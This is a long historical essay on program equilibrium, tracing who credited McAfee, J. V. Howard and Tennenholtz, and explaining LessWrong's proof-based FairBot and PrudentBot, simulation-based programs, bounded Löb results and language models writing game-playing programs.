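Van der Hoek and colleagues named Tennenholtz as the originator of program equilibrium in the 2010 conference version of their paper, whose eleven references include none by J. V. Howard. In the longer version, which the *International Journal of Game Theory* received on 8 December 2010 and put online a year later, they named Howard instead.

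The authors also renamed "stable" outcomes "coherent" and added a long comparison with logic programming. They do not explain the new credit to J. V. Howard. They thank three reviewers for "very helpful comments and suggestions" but do not say what these were.

Wärneryd had already cited J. V. Howard alongside Tennenholtz in a draft dated April 2009. He thanks Binmore, whose suggestion J. V. Howard had used, for comments on earlier versions. Binmore could have pointed Wärneryd to J. V. Howard's 1988 paper, but Wärneryd does not say so in the draft, and he could also have found the paper through Rubinstein's book, which he cites.

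The works of these years differ considerably in whom they cite:

| Work | Tennenholtz | Kalai and coauthors | J. V. Howard | McAfee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortnow, December 2008 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Peters and Szentes, January 2009 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Wärneryd, April 2009 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Van der Hoek and colleagues, 2010 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Van der Hoek and colleagues, 2011 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
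| *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, 2013 | Yes | Yes | Not in the indexed references | Not in the indexed references |

Van der Hoek and colleagues had evidently read J. V. Howard's paper, since they quote it with page numbers and describe the BASIC program. They leave out McAfee, although the same paper credits him with an independent and earlier discovery. They also credit J. V. Howard with the concept of program equilibrium, which is generous because he judged his program only by its results in a tournament.

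In another respect, van der Hoek and colleagues give J. V. Howard too little credit. They write that both he and Tennenholtz required the players' programs to be identical, and that Howard "rightly objects" that two such players are really one individual. Howard raised this objection in order to answer it. He proposed comparing subroutines to avoid requiring identical text, but their account leaves this out.

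## LessWrong's own discovery and its meeting with the academic papers, 2009 to 2014

Vladimir Slepnev, a Google engineer in Zurich who wrote on LessWrong as cousin_it, brought the self-recognising program to the forum in April 2009. His post *Reformalizing PD* describes a tournament in which each pair of programs plays one Prisoner's Dilemma and each program receives the other's source code. Slepnev's program starts with a fixed block of code called PREFIX, which checks whether the opponent's text starts with the same block. If it does, the program cooperates; otherwise, it runs whatever code its author put after the block.

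Two such programs can differ in everything after the prefix, so this is closer to J. V. Howard's comparison of subroutines than to his BASIC program. The prefix also prevents decoys because it runs first. One reader tried to cheat by adding a line that redefined "cooperate" as "defect". That line would have to come before the prefix, so the program would no longer start with the prefix.

The prefix itself was still brittle. Another reader noted that adding a code comment to it would end cooperation, even though the comment changed nothing the program did. Slepnev replied that programmers could agree on a prefix beforehand or, if they couldn't talk, all choose the alphabetically first one that worked.

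Slepnev at first claimed that every author would benefit from adding the prefix. A reader objected that a program with the prefix can never exploit another program that has it, and Slepnev corrected the post. A weaker claim, that the program was evolutionarily stable, survived the discussion. J. V. Howard had reached much the same conclusion from his own imaginary tournament.

LessWrong users came to call this "quining cooperation", after the quine, a program that prints its own text. Morpheus's entry in the forum's wiki, *Quining Cooperation*, defines it as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which players can cooperate "whenever their decision processes are symmetric".

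### Could the forum have influenced the economists?

The dates rule this out for the main academic papers:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2004 | Tennenholtz publishes "Program Equilibrium"; Kalai and coauthors present their first results |
| December 2008 | Fortnow finishes a working paper that already cites a draft by Peters and Szentes |
| January 2009 | Peters and Szentes date a working paper of their own |
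| Early 2009 | LessWrong opens |
| April 2009 | Slepnev posts the prefix program |
| 2010 | Slepnev posts the first programs that cooperate by proof |

LessWrong grew out of an older blog, Overcoming Bias, which had also discussed the Prisoner's Dilemma. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* places the creation of both sites between 2006 and 2009, so even the blog came too late to have influenced Tennenholtz or the talks by Kalai and coauthors. Fortnow started from Tennenholtz's model and thanked Ehud Kalai and Szentes, so little in his work needs to be explained by a blog's influence. Van der Hoek and colleagues wrote late enough to have read LessWrong, but their method came from model checking and did not involve a search for proofs.

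Slepnev, however, could have read any of these papers before he posted, and the only evidence that he had not is his own account from 2012.

### Two puzzles about proofs

In 2010 Slepnev published *AI cooperation in practice*, which is about what two programs will do. It was online by 9 October, when a reading list for researchers linked to it. The first program, *A*, has access to its own source code. It checks every possible proof up to some enormous length. If it finds a proof that *A* returns 1, it returns 1, and otherwise it returns 0.

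*A* returns 1, because it only checks proofs and a short enough proof exists. Some readers thought the answer was 0. They argued that to find out what it would return, *A* would first have to find out what it would return, and so on until its time ran out. The argument fails because *A* never runs itself.

In the second puzzle, programs *A* and *B* each have access to the source code of both. Each searches for a proof that the two programs return the same value and, if it finds one, returns 1, meaning "cooperate". They may use different proof systems and different limits on proof length. Slepnev argued that they would cooperate, but warned that his proof might be wrong because he had studied the subject for only four days.

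Slepnev built on an idea from Vladimir Nesov, a computer science student in Moscow. According to Nesov's summary in *Robust Cooperation* (2014), a history of the work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, he worked out in May 2010 how one program could reason about its effect on another program that contains it. The two discussed this on a mailing list, and Slepnev then applied the technique to the Prisoner's Dilemma.

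Slepnev presented the second puzzle as a formal version of a strategy proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder: cooperate if and only if you expect the other player to cooperate if and only if you do. Read literally, this strategy is Danielson's reciprocal cooperator, which exploits anyone who cooperates unconditionally. Slepnev's program cooperates with such an opponent, because proving that the two moves are equal then amounts to proving that the program itself cooperates, as in the first puzzle, and it finds such a proof.

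### Löb's theorem and FairBot

Both answers depend on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It concerns formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, or PA, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Let □*S* be the statement that PA can prove *S*. PA can express this statement because proofs, like programs, have Gödel numbers. Löb's theorem is:

*If PA proves "□*S* implies* S*", then PA proves* S.

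By Löb's theorem, PA proves "□*S* implies *S*" only when it also proves *S*, even though everything PA proves is true.

The theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose PA proves "□*S* implies *S*", and add "*S* is false" to PA as a new axiom. The enlarged system proves that PA has no proof of *S*, which is the same as proving that adding "*S* is false" to PA creates no contradiction. The enlarged system has therefore proved its own consistency, so by Gödel's result it is inconsistent. This means "*S* is false" contradicts PA, so PA proves *S*.

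In the first puzzle, let *S* be "*A* returns 1". Leaving aside the limit on proof length, if a proof of *S* exists, *A* will find it and return 1. PA can prove this, so it proves *S*.

Barasz and colleagues use a simpler program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, called FairBot. It cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. In his post announcing the preprint, co-author Patrick LaVictoire credits FairBot to Slepnev's 2010 post, although Slepnev's programs looked for a proof that the two moves were equal.

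Suppose two people have written FairBot independently, and their source code differs. Let *P* be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and *Q* be "the second cooperates with the first".

1. From the two texts, PA proves "□*Q* implies *P*" and "□*P* implies *Q*".
2. So PA proves that if □*P* and □*Q* both hold, then *P* and *Q* are both true.
3. A proof of "*P* and *Q*" contains a proof of each, so □(*P* and *Q*) implies both □*P* and □*Q*.
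4. Together, these steps give "□(*P* and *Q*) implies *P* and *Q*".
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "*P* and *Q*".

Each FairBot therefore finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and both cooperate.

The two imitators of Nigel Howard's time could equally well both defect, but two FairBots cannot. A FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. PA can prove that both FairBots cooperate, but it cannot prove that either defects, because it would have to prove that no proof of the opponent's cooperation exists. An inconsistent system proves everything, so PA would then be proving its own consistency, which it cannot do.

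FairBot never cooperates with a defector, provided that PA proves only truths, so two FairBots form a program equilibrium. If Column submits a different program, Row's FairBot cooperates only if the new program does too, so Column gets at most 2. The same argument applies to any two programs that cooperate with each other and that no other program can exploit, even if they have nothing else in common. In Tennenholtz's language, two programs with different texts could not form a cooperative equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

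### The missing keywords

In 2012 Slepnev was turning the forum's results into an academic paper. The first theorem in his draft was that the self-recognising program is a best reply to itself, a result Tennenholtz had published eight years earlier. When a reader suggested that a folk theorem should also hold, Slepnev replied that he already had one, which he called "freaky fairness". Another user had refuted it for more than two players, but Slepnev still believed it held for two. He evidently did not yet know of Tennenholtz's second theorem, which covers any number of players.

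He reported the discovery that summer in *AI cooperation is already studied in academia as “program equilibrium”*. About a month earlier, he wrote, he had accidentally found out that others had already studied quining cooperation. He listed three papers and matched two of them to ideas from the forum:

| Paper | What Slepnev recognised in it |
|---|---|
| Tennenholtz, 2004 | Programs that cooperate by inspecting each other's source code |
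| Fortnow, 2009 | A counterpart of Benja Fallenstein's method for correlated play |
| Peters and Szentes, 2012 | Quining cooperation for functions that a formula can define, even if no program can compute them |

A commenter asked Slepnev whether he had searched the literature before. He had, but with the wrong keywords. At his request, LaVictoire, then a postdoctoral mathematician, had also searched for work on quining cooperation and missed the papers. Slepnev thought he had found Fortnow's paper while looking for articles about decisions with limited computing time, which is plausible because its title includes "Computation Time". None of the three titles contains "quining", "source code" or "Prisoner's Dilemma".

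Slepnev's own account is strong evidence of independent discovery, because he gave it soon after the event and had nothing to gain from it. He wrote that the episode had given him "a mini-crisis of faith, and a new appreciation of academia".

The post mentions neither McAfee nor J. V. Howard. A reader of Fortnow would find all three papers on Slepnev's list, and Fortnow cites neither man. One commenter recommended a short introduction by Michael Wooldridge, whose paper with van der Hoek and Witteveen had already credited Howard. Howard's paper credits McAfee, so a reader could have traced the idea back to 1984 by following a few references. Another commenter advised reading papers for their discussion of earlier work instead of their results, and someone replied that they usually skipped introductions, which had "bitten me several times already".

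Slepnev also said he thought academics had not yet found "Loebian cooperation" (cooperation by way of Löb's theorem) or the forum's formal models of updateless decision theory, a theory by Wei Dai that recommends taking only the closed box in Newcomb's problem. He added that he might easily be wrong. He seems to have been right about Loebian cooperation, since the contracts in Peters and Szentes's proofs only compare Gödel numbers, and van der Hoek and colleagues' strategies do not search for proofs.

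### PrudentBot

FairBot's one clear weakness is that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, getting 2 when it could defect and get 3. Some people, like Gauthier, may think this a virtue. Barasz and colleagues answer with a deliberately silly example. A person with a cold must decide whether to go out and infect friends. The virus could have mutated into something worse but, like an unconditional cooperator, never does. Nobody feels obliged to repay the virus by spreading it. LaVictoire's point was that much of nature behaves this way, and a program should not make concessions to things like rocks just because they don't harm it.

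He had been working on the problem since 2012. His first attempt, Masquerade, had a flaw that Slepnev pointed out and LaVictoire repaired, but it still did not cooperate with the original FairBot. At a workshop that MIRI held in April 2013, Mihály Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff wrote software to work out how such programs play against each other. Near the end of the workshop Paul Christiano, a graduate student at Berkeley, devised PrudentBot. It cooperates if both of these conditions hold:

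- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against a program that always defects.

PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. The second test needs this axiom to prove that FairBot defects against a constant defector. FairBot does so only because PA has no proof that the defector cooperates. PA cannot prove that no such proof exists, since that would prove its own consistency, but PA+1 can. If PrudentBot used PA for both tests, it could not cooperate even with copies of itself.

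An unconditional cooperator fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects and gets 3. FairBot passes it. PrudentBot's move against FairBot then depends only on the first test, and Löb's theorem produces mutual cooperation as before. The same reasoning works for two PrudentBots. With J. V. Howard's payoffs, the programs in the left column get:

| | Always cooperates | Always defects | Self-recognising | FairBot | PrudentBot |
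|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-recognising** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Barasz and colleagues do not cite Danielson, but FairBot and PrudentBot earn the same payoffs as his constrained maximiser and reciprocal cooperator did in the corresponding games. Their rules are nearly the same too, except that Danielson's reciprocal cooperator checks whether the opponent would defect in return for defection, while PrudentBot checks how the opponent treats a particular defector. When two PrudentBots meet, Löb's theorem removes the obstacle that Philipps saw to cooperation between reciprocal cooperators.

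PrudentBot has to check how its opponent acts toward a third program. Barasz and colleagues proved that a program of this kind cannot both provably cooperate with FairBot and defect against an unconditional cooperator if it checks only how the opponent acts toward it. Once PA proves that the program cooperates with FairBot, PA also proves that FairBot cooperates in return, so the program cannot distinguish FairBot from a program that always cooperates.

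### Proof compared with text, kinship and simulation

Unlike J. V. Howard's program, which compares texts symbol by symbol, FairBot makes a choice that doesn't depend on the wording of its opponent's code. LaVictoire and colleagues point out that a FairBot written in BASIC would cooperate with one written in the language of recursion theory, while J. V. Howard's and McAfee's programs would not cooperate with versions of themselves in another language. The two FairBots can even use different axioms, if their systems share a core strong enough for the argument.

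Barasz and colleagues defined a class of such programs, the modal agents. A modal agent's move depends only on what it can prove about the opponent's moves against it and against simpler programs. Each modal agent corresponds to a formula in provability logic, where □ means "it is provable that". Modal agents treat two opponents alike if PA proves that the two behave identically. The self-recognising program can treat two such opponents differently, so it is not a modal agent.

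FairBot can also cooperate with programs outside its own family, which Nakayama's kinship-recognising programs never do. This is consistent with Nakayama's limit on recognising strangers, because FairBot doesn't need to classify every opponent correctly. It searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. It may therefore defect against a stranger that would have cooperated, but it never cooperates with one that defects against it.

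Two PrudentBots can still fail to cooperate with each other. In the discussion below LaVictoire's announcement, a reader asked about one PrudentBot that uses PA and PA+1 and another that uses PA+1 and PA+2. They defect against each other, since PA+1 cannot prove its own consistency. Using a much stronger system for the second test fixes this. A PrudentBot with PA and PA+100 cooperates with a wide range of others and takes no extra risk.

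Simulation also depends on a program's behaviour instead of its text, but it leads to the endless regress that J. V. Howard described. A search for proofs up to a fixed length always stops, and a proof can establish what a program will do without running it. Slepnev had considered simulation in 2009, in a second tournament where programs could not read each other but could run each other in a perfect simulator. He gave them random numbers so that they could end the regress, and guessed that two programs would always finish against each other if each finished against its own copy.

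A reader refuted this with a program that cooperates at once with probability one half, and otherwise keeps simulating its opponent until the opponent cooperates. The program halts against a copy of itself, but runs forever half the time against a program that always defects.

*Prisoners dilemma with visible source code* announced a LessWrong tournament in June 2013, and a better design, MimicBot, appeared in its comments. MimicBot usually simulates its opponent and copies its move, but with a small probability ε it cooperates without simulating. If ε is 0.01, two MimicBots produce a chain of about 100 simulations on average, and every program in the chain cooperates. But a program that always defects exploits MimicBot in about one game in a hundred.

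FairBot avoids that loss but needs far more computing time. The tournament allowed ten seconds per program, and LaVictoire said he would not enter a program that searched through proofs because it would always run out of time. Modal agents that recognise each other as such could instead compute the result directly from their formulas, which is much faster. Programs with limited time also need a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Barasz and colleagues assumed such a version, and Andrew Critch later proved one in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016).

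The modal formulas also solve a problem that van der Hoek and colleagues had left open, which was that their conditional strategies could have several coherent outcomes or none. If each condition is about what PA can prove instead of what the other player does, exactly one outcome fits both formulas.

### What robustness costs

One commenter on the announcement argued that FairBot's tolerance makes it less stable than the self-recognising program. A population of self-recognising programs punishes every newcomer. In a population of FairBots, an unconditional cooperator gets 2, the same as everyone else, so such cooperators can spread by chance. If they make up a share *c* of the population, a rare defector averages

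3*c* + 1 × (1 − *c*) = 1 + 2*c*

A FairBot still gets 2, so defectors do better once more than half the population cooperates unconditionally. PrudentBot defects against unconditional cooperators, but FairBots and PrudentBots earn the same when they play each other, so the commenter expected a PrudentBot population to drift into a FairBot one and then decay. That outcome depends on a long run of chance events, and a few surviving PrudentBots would slow the decay by exploiting the cooperators.

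No program, including PrudentBot, is best against every opponent, because someone can always write an opponent that cooperates with everyone except that program. Barasz and colleagues looked for a weaker sense in which a modal agent could be optimal, but found only obstacles.

### Whom the modal-agent papers credit

LaVictoire posted the preprint on LessWrong in June 2013, and he and his coauthors released a revised version in January 2014. The workshop paper by LaVictoire and colleagues followed that year. MIRI's *New Paper* (2014) calls it "essentially a shortened version" of the longer one. Both credit a long line of academic work:

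| Predecessor | Barasz and colleagues | LaVictoire and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| McAfee, 1984 | Yes, without a date | Yes |
| Binmore, 1987 | Yes | Yes |
| J. V. Howard, 1988 | Yes | Yes |
| Anderlini, 1990 | Yes | No |
| Canning, 1992 | Yes | No |
| Tennenholtz, 2004 | Yes | Yes |
| Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2009 | Yes | Yes |
| Fortnow, 2009 | Yes | Yes |
| Kalai and coauthors, 2010 | Yes | Yes |
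| Van der Hoek and colleagues, 2011 | Yes | Yes |
| Peters and Szentes, 2012 | Yes | Yes |

Both papers list McAfee and J. V. Howard, whom Tennenholtz, Fortnow, and Peters and Szentes had left out. The forum's writers, who had missed the whole literature until 2012, now gave a fuller history than most of the academics had. They credit the self-recognising program to McAfee and J. V. Howard and write that Tennenholtz "reproduced this result". The workshop paper adds that McAfee and J. V. Howard worked independently. Both papers credit Slepnev's unpublished draft with the proof that FairBots cooperate.

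The authors must have found the older papers between the summer of 2012 and June 2013, when LaVictoire wrote in his announcement that the self-recognising program had been known "since at least the 1980s". They probably followed the references from van der Hoek and colleagues to J. V. Howard, and from him to McAfee. Their remark about the language of McAfee's formula suggests that they had also seen his article.

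The longer paper cites Anderlini and Canning for the earlier results on why no program can be optimal. The workshop paper leaves out that discussion, so it cites neither of them.

Some people on the forum took longer to learn this history. In the discussion of the 2013 tournament, one participant proposed cooperating with any program whose first 117 characters matched, repeating Slepnev's prefix idea. Another gave the keyword "program equilibrium" and linked to the 2012 post. MIRI's history of the proof-based work begins in December 2011 and mentions none of the academic papers on program equilibrium.

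The two modal-agent papers cite neither Nakayama's work on kinship nor Rubinstein's book, and they credit Tennenholtz with the observation that two self-recognising programs form a Nash equilibrium, which Rubinstein had published in 1998.

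## Who has cited whom since 2014

The modal-agent papers of 2014 credited McAfee, J. V. Howard and most of the academics who came after them, so a later writer could have learned nearly the whole history from one reference list. Five later papers show how much of it survived:

- Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, studied programs that search for proofs of limited length.
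- Caspar Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* asked whether different kinds of cooperative program cooperate with each other.
- Cooper and colleagues asked which agreements programs can support by simulating one another.
- Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models write the programs.
- Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, had a computer check much of the theory.

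| Paper | Year | McAfee and J. V. Howard | Rubinstein's book | Tennenholtz | Kalai and coauthors | Modal agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critch and colleagues | 2022 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* | 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cooper and colleagues | 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not in its introduction | Yes |
| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner | 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
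| Duclaux and colleagues | 2026 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

This is a small sample, chosen by subject rather than at random. All five papers come from researchers close to AI safety or cooperative AI, who are the most likely to know about modal agents. The table therefore cannot show how often economists cite the forum's work.

The table does show a pattern in who cites the work from the 1980s. Oesterheld is an author of both papers that cite McAfee and J. V. Howard, and the first author of *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, which also credits them. The other three papers in the table name neither, although their authors could easily have found the references. Critch and colleagues cite both modal-agent papers, and Duclaux and colleagues cite Cooper and colleagues, whose paper names McAfee and J. V. Howard in its first sentence. These authors probably credited the paper that named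 the concept and didn't look for earlier work. Tennenholtz's omission in 2004 is better evidence that he didn't know about the earlier work, because he had no such reference list to consult.

Searching for citations by surname can give a false match for McAfee, because Critch and colleagues cite a different McAfee, Andrew, who co-wrote an article about artificial intelligence in business.

Later papers also cite the middle of the academic history less often. Critch and colleagues, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, Duclaux and colleagues, and Oesterheld in his 2022 note do not cite Fortnow, van der Hoek and colleagues, or Peters and Szentes. Both modal-agent papers had cited all three.

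Outside this group, *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) extends Hofstadter's superrationality to asymmetric games. It mentions only Tennenholtz's version of program equilibrium, and objects that two programs that match in the actual game would not necessarily still match if one player had chosen differently. Modal agents would have been relevant, since they cooperate without matching, but they would not have answered the objection, because a player who switches programs still leaves the opponent's program unchanged.

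### Simulation with a small chance of stopping

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) wanted programs that would cooperate without having identical texts. The article appeared in *Theory and Decision*, which had printed J. V. Howard's program thirty years earlier. Oesterheld's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma follows the same rule as MimicBot, from the comments on the 2013 LessWrong tournament. It cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the simulated move. If both players submit it, the chain of simulations ends in cooperation after an average of (1 − ε)/ε simulations, or 19 if ε is 0.05.

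Now suppose that Column submits something else, which cooperates with probability *p* against Row's program. Row's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*p*. With J. V. Howard's payoffs, Column gets

1 + 2[ε + (1 − ε)*p*] − *p* = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)*p*

If ε is less than one half, Column's payoff rises with *p*, so Column does best by always cooperating. A Column who always defects gets 1 + 2ε, or 1.1 when ε is 0.05, compared with 2 for cooperating. This is the same condition as in the repeated game, where the discount factor δ, which corresponds to 1 − ε, had to be at least one half.

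Oesterheld generalized this connection. A strategy for a repeated game needs an opening move and a way of reacting to the opponent's last move. The opening move becomes the program's move when it stops without simulating its opponent, and the reaction becomes its response to the simulated move. The program above comes from tit-for-tat. He proved that such programs inherit properties of the original strategies. For example, a constant defector gains a little from tit-for-tat in the first round, and from the program whenever it stops at once.

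Oesterheld calls the program new in his abstract, although MimicBot came first. He knew about the 2013 tournament by February 2026, when Filan interviewed him for the podcast episode *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, but he recalled it for entries that searched their opponents for particular words. He may or may not have seen MimicBot before writing the article. His general theory goes well beyond anything in the tournament thread.

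Filan thought it wasteful for two copies of a program to simulate each other so many times when one proof could settle the matter. Oesterheld agreed, but suggested a clever compiler could recognise the pattern and simply draw the length of the chain of simulations at random. Simulation also works on programs too opaque for proofs, such as large neural networks.

The program sees only one simulated move, so it cannot punish a single defection forever, as players do in Fudenberg and Maskin's proof. It also cannot safely simulate two opponents. If three players submit programs that do this, each simulation starts 2(1 − ε) more on average. When ε is below one half, that average is more than one, and the simulations may multiply without end.

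### Proofs of limited length

The forum's FairBot has a different practical problem, because no computer can search all the proofs in Peano arithmetic. Critch and colleagues worked with a version that checks only proofs of up to *k* characters. They called it DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Its counterpart, CUPOD, cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect.

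The limit *k* can change the result. Against a constant defector, CUPOD cooperates if *k* is 10, because the proof doesn't fit in ten characters. If *k* is a billion, it finds the proof and defects.

For large *k*, two CUPODs defect against each other and two DUPOCs cooperate. This is surprising because CUPOD looks friendlier: it never exploits anyone, whereas DUPOC only makes sure that nobody exploits it. Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem explains both results, and the argument doesn't depend on which move is better for the players. If a short proof that two CUPODs defect would make them defect, then such a proof exists, and they find it.

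Most people expect the proof search to loop until it reaches its limit. Critch and colleagues presented the DUPOC case to about 100 computer science graduate students and academics. After five minutes' discussion in small groups, around 95% predicted defection.

The paper applies this to institutions that can inspect each other's rules and staff. If each of two institutions has a policy of cooperating once it knows that the other will, they could sign a document stating that both will cooperate, with the inspection records attached. Unlike Kalai and coauthors' contracts, which bind the people who sign them, the document would enforce nothing, but reading it would give each institution the knowledge its policy requires. The analogy assumes that an institution's policies are as dependable as a program, but a real institution can change its policies after the inspection.

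Critch and colleagues also listed ten open problems, including what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. Symmetry suggests they make opposite moves, but the proof checker in each program treats "C" and "D" as particular letters, and swapping them might turn a short proof into a long one.

Duclaux and colleagues removed this obstacle by choosing a suitable proof system. They added two symbols for the moves to Peano arithmetic, along with an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. The solution then takes four steps:

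1. Exchanging the two symbols throughout a proof produces another valid proof of the same length.
2. The same exchange turns DUPOC into CUPOD and CUPOD into DUPOC.
3. The two programs therefore make opposite moves when they meet.
4. DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

This holds for every *k*. With J. V. Howard's payoffs, DUPOC gets 3 and CUPOD gets 0.

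They also found a mistake in one of the earlier paper's examples. A program called DIMCID defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". It defects against an unconditional cooperator, although Critch and colleagues said it would cooperate and marked the exercise as easy. Because this opponent never defects, the statement is true only if DIMCID defects. A short proof that DIMCID defects would therefore make it defect, so by Löb's theorem it does.

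Other cases remain open because proving that a search has failed can take longer than the search. One example is a program that cooperates with everyone except CUPOD, which it identifies by looking for a proof that its opponent has CUPOD's text. Against DUPOC this search fails, so the program cooperates. To cooperate in return, DUPOC must prove within its own limit that the search will fail. Whether it can depends on an unsolved question about how long consistency proofs must be. PrudentBot avoided a similar difficulty by using a stronger proof system for its second test, but programs with limited time can only raise the limit.

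Duclaux and colleagues wrote the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The work took about two months and 159,000 lines, most of them written by AI agents. In the open cases, the checked theorem states how the result depends on the unsolved question.

### Do the different programs cooperate?

By 2022 there were several ways to write a cooperative program that did not depend on exact text, including proofs and simulation. Oesterheld's note shows that FairBot, which uses proofs, and a program that uses simulation would cooperate with each other.

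1. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of *E*, so □*E* implies *F*.
2. The simulating program either cooperates at once or copies FairBot, so *F* implies *E*.
3. Together these give "□*E* implies *E*", and Peano arithmetic can prove it from the two texts.
4. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves *E*. FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, and so does the simulating program.

PrudentBot cooperates only with opponents that provably defect against a constant defector, but the simulating program cooperates with probability ε even against a defector. Oesterheld therefore relaxed PrudentBot's test to require only that the opponent defect against the constant defector with probability at least θ. The two programs cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε, which is 0.95 when ε is 0.05. Otherwise, PrudentBot defects.

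The note also covers a program from Critch and colleagues that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Any two of these four programs cooperate and form an equilibrium, but none of them reaches a stable agreement with the self-recognising program, which defects against them all.

This result is the closest technical link between the two lines of work. It uses Tennenholtz's equilibrium to assess the forum's proof-based programs alongside one modelled on tit-for-tat. It covers only four particular programs, because nobody has settled what "robust" should mean in general. Oesterheld told Filan that a game theorist who came to his conference poster found the lack of a formal definition strange. The usual aim is that a program should respond to what its opponent does and not to how it is written, but it is harder to say how a program should respond to small changes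 in behaviour, such as how severely it should punish an opponent that cooperates 95% of the time.

The interview also covered unconditional cooperators. FairBot and the simulating program both cooperate with them, and LaVictoire had argued that a program should not make concessions to things like rocks. Oesterheld agreed about rocks, but pointed out that a strategic opponent might submit an unconditional cooperator as part of a plan. Suppose Column picks at random from a list of programs. The first cooperates with everyone, the second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the first, the third only with those that cooperate with the second, and so on. Row gains a point by exploiting the first program, but the second then defects and Row loses a point. If Row defects in return, the third defects as well.

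PrudentBot's test does not address this, because it checks how an opponent responds to a program that always defects. Ideally, Row would check whether this opponent would defect because Row did. Oesterheld thought this was hard to define for a program that makes only one move.

### Three players and a shared source of chance

None of the four programs yields Tennenholtz's folk theorem for every number of players. Cooper and colleagues asked whether simulation could, and first had to keep the number of simulations from growing.

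They treated chance as an input. Each program receives an endless sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1, and counts how many come before the first number below ε. The count tells the program which round of an imaginary repeated game it is in. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04. Two numbers come before 0.04, so the program acts as if it were in round three. To find out what happened earlier, it runs every player's program, including its own, on shortened sequences:

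| Imaginary round | Sequence given to the simulated programs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04, … |
| 2 | 0.35, 0.04, … |
| 3, the actual decision | 0.62, 0.35, 0.04, … |

All the simulations stop at the same 0.04, however many players there are. The programs now have access to the whole history of the simulated game, so they can punish a defection forever. A simulated program cannot detect that it is in a simulation, just as players in a repeated game may not know which round is the last. The number of simulations still grows exponentially if the programs rerun each one whenever they need it, but they can store the results and run each player's program only once per round.

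If all the players receive the same random sequence, the method gives a folk theorem for correlated strategies that leave every player above the threat point. Kalai and coauthors had also covered correlated strategies, but their players created the lottery themselves and didn't need the outside source of shared random numbers that these programs require.

Without that source, some agreements fail. Cooper and colleagues give the example of three pirates with 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects can take 14 and leave the cooperators with nothing. Any two pirates can hold the third to 9 by each hiring a lawyer, which gives everyone 9 whatever the third does, but one lawyer alone cannot stop a defector.

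Now each pirate's program has its own random numbers, and pirate 1 submits a program that looks at the number just after the stopping point and defects if it is below 3/4. When pirate 2's program simulates pirate 1, it uses pirate 2's numbers. The number after the stopping point is the same in all its simulations, so pirate 1 appears to defect either in every imaginary round or in none. Pirate 2 therefore sees a defection with probability 3/4. Pirate 3 does too, but independently, so they both hire lawyers only 9/16 of the time. Pirate 1 then gets:

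| | Both others hire lawyers (9/16) | They do not (7/16) |
|---|---|---|
| **Pirate 1 defects (3/4)** | 9 | 14 |
| **Pirate 1 cooperates (1/4)** | 9 | 10 |

Pirate 1 averages 10.75, compared with 10 for keeping the agreement. If the other two punish by defecting instead, pirate 1 still averages about 10.66. Tennenholtz's programs can support this agreement because they all detect a changed text with certainty.

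The difficulty disappears if each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one for each player's move. Punishments then add up, whether or not the punishers act at the same moment. J. V. Howard's Prisoner's Dilemma has this form. For such games, Cooper and colleagues proved a folk theorem with private random numbers, provided the players randomise independently and each gets more than at the threat point.

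More elaborate simulating programs can support a few more agreements. Cooper and colleagues proved that, without shared random numbers, no programs of this kind can support every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's theorem, but they left open exactly which outcomes such programs can support. Comparing program texts supports more outcomes than simulation but is more brittle.

### Language models as players

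For most of this history, people wrote the programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had language models write them, after testing whether the models could understand a strategy from its code. They asked the models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator. The best model, o4-mini, answered correctly 88% of the time. It still scored 84% when random strings replaced all the names in the code, so it was not relying on labels such as "TitForTat". Much stronger models have appeared since.

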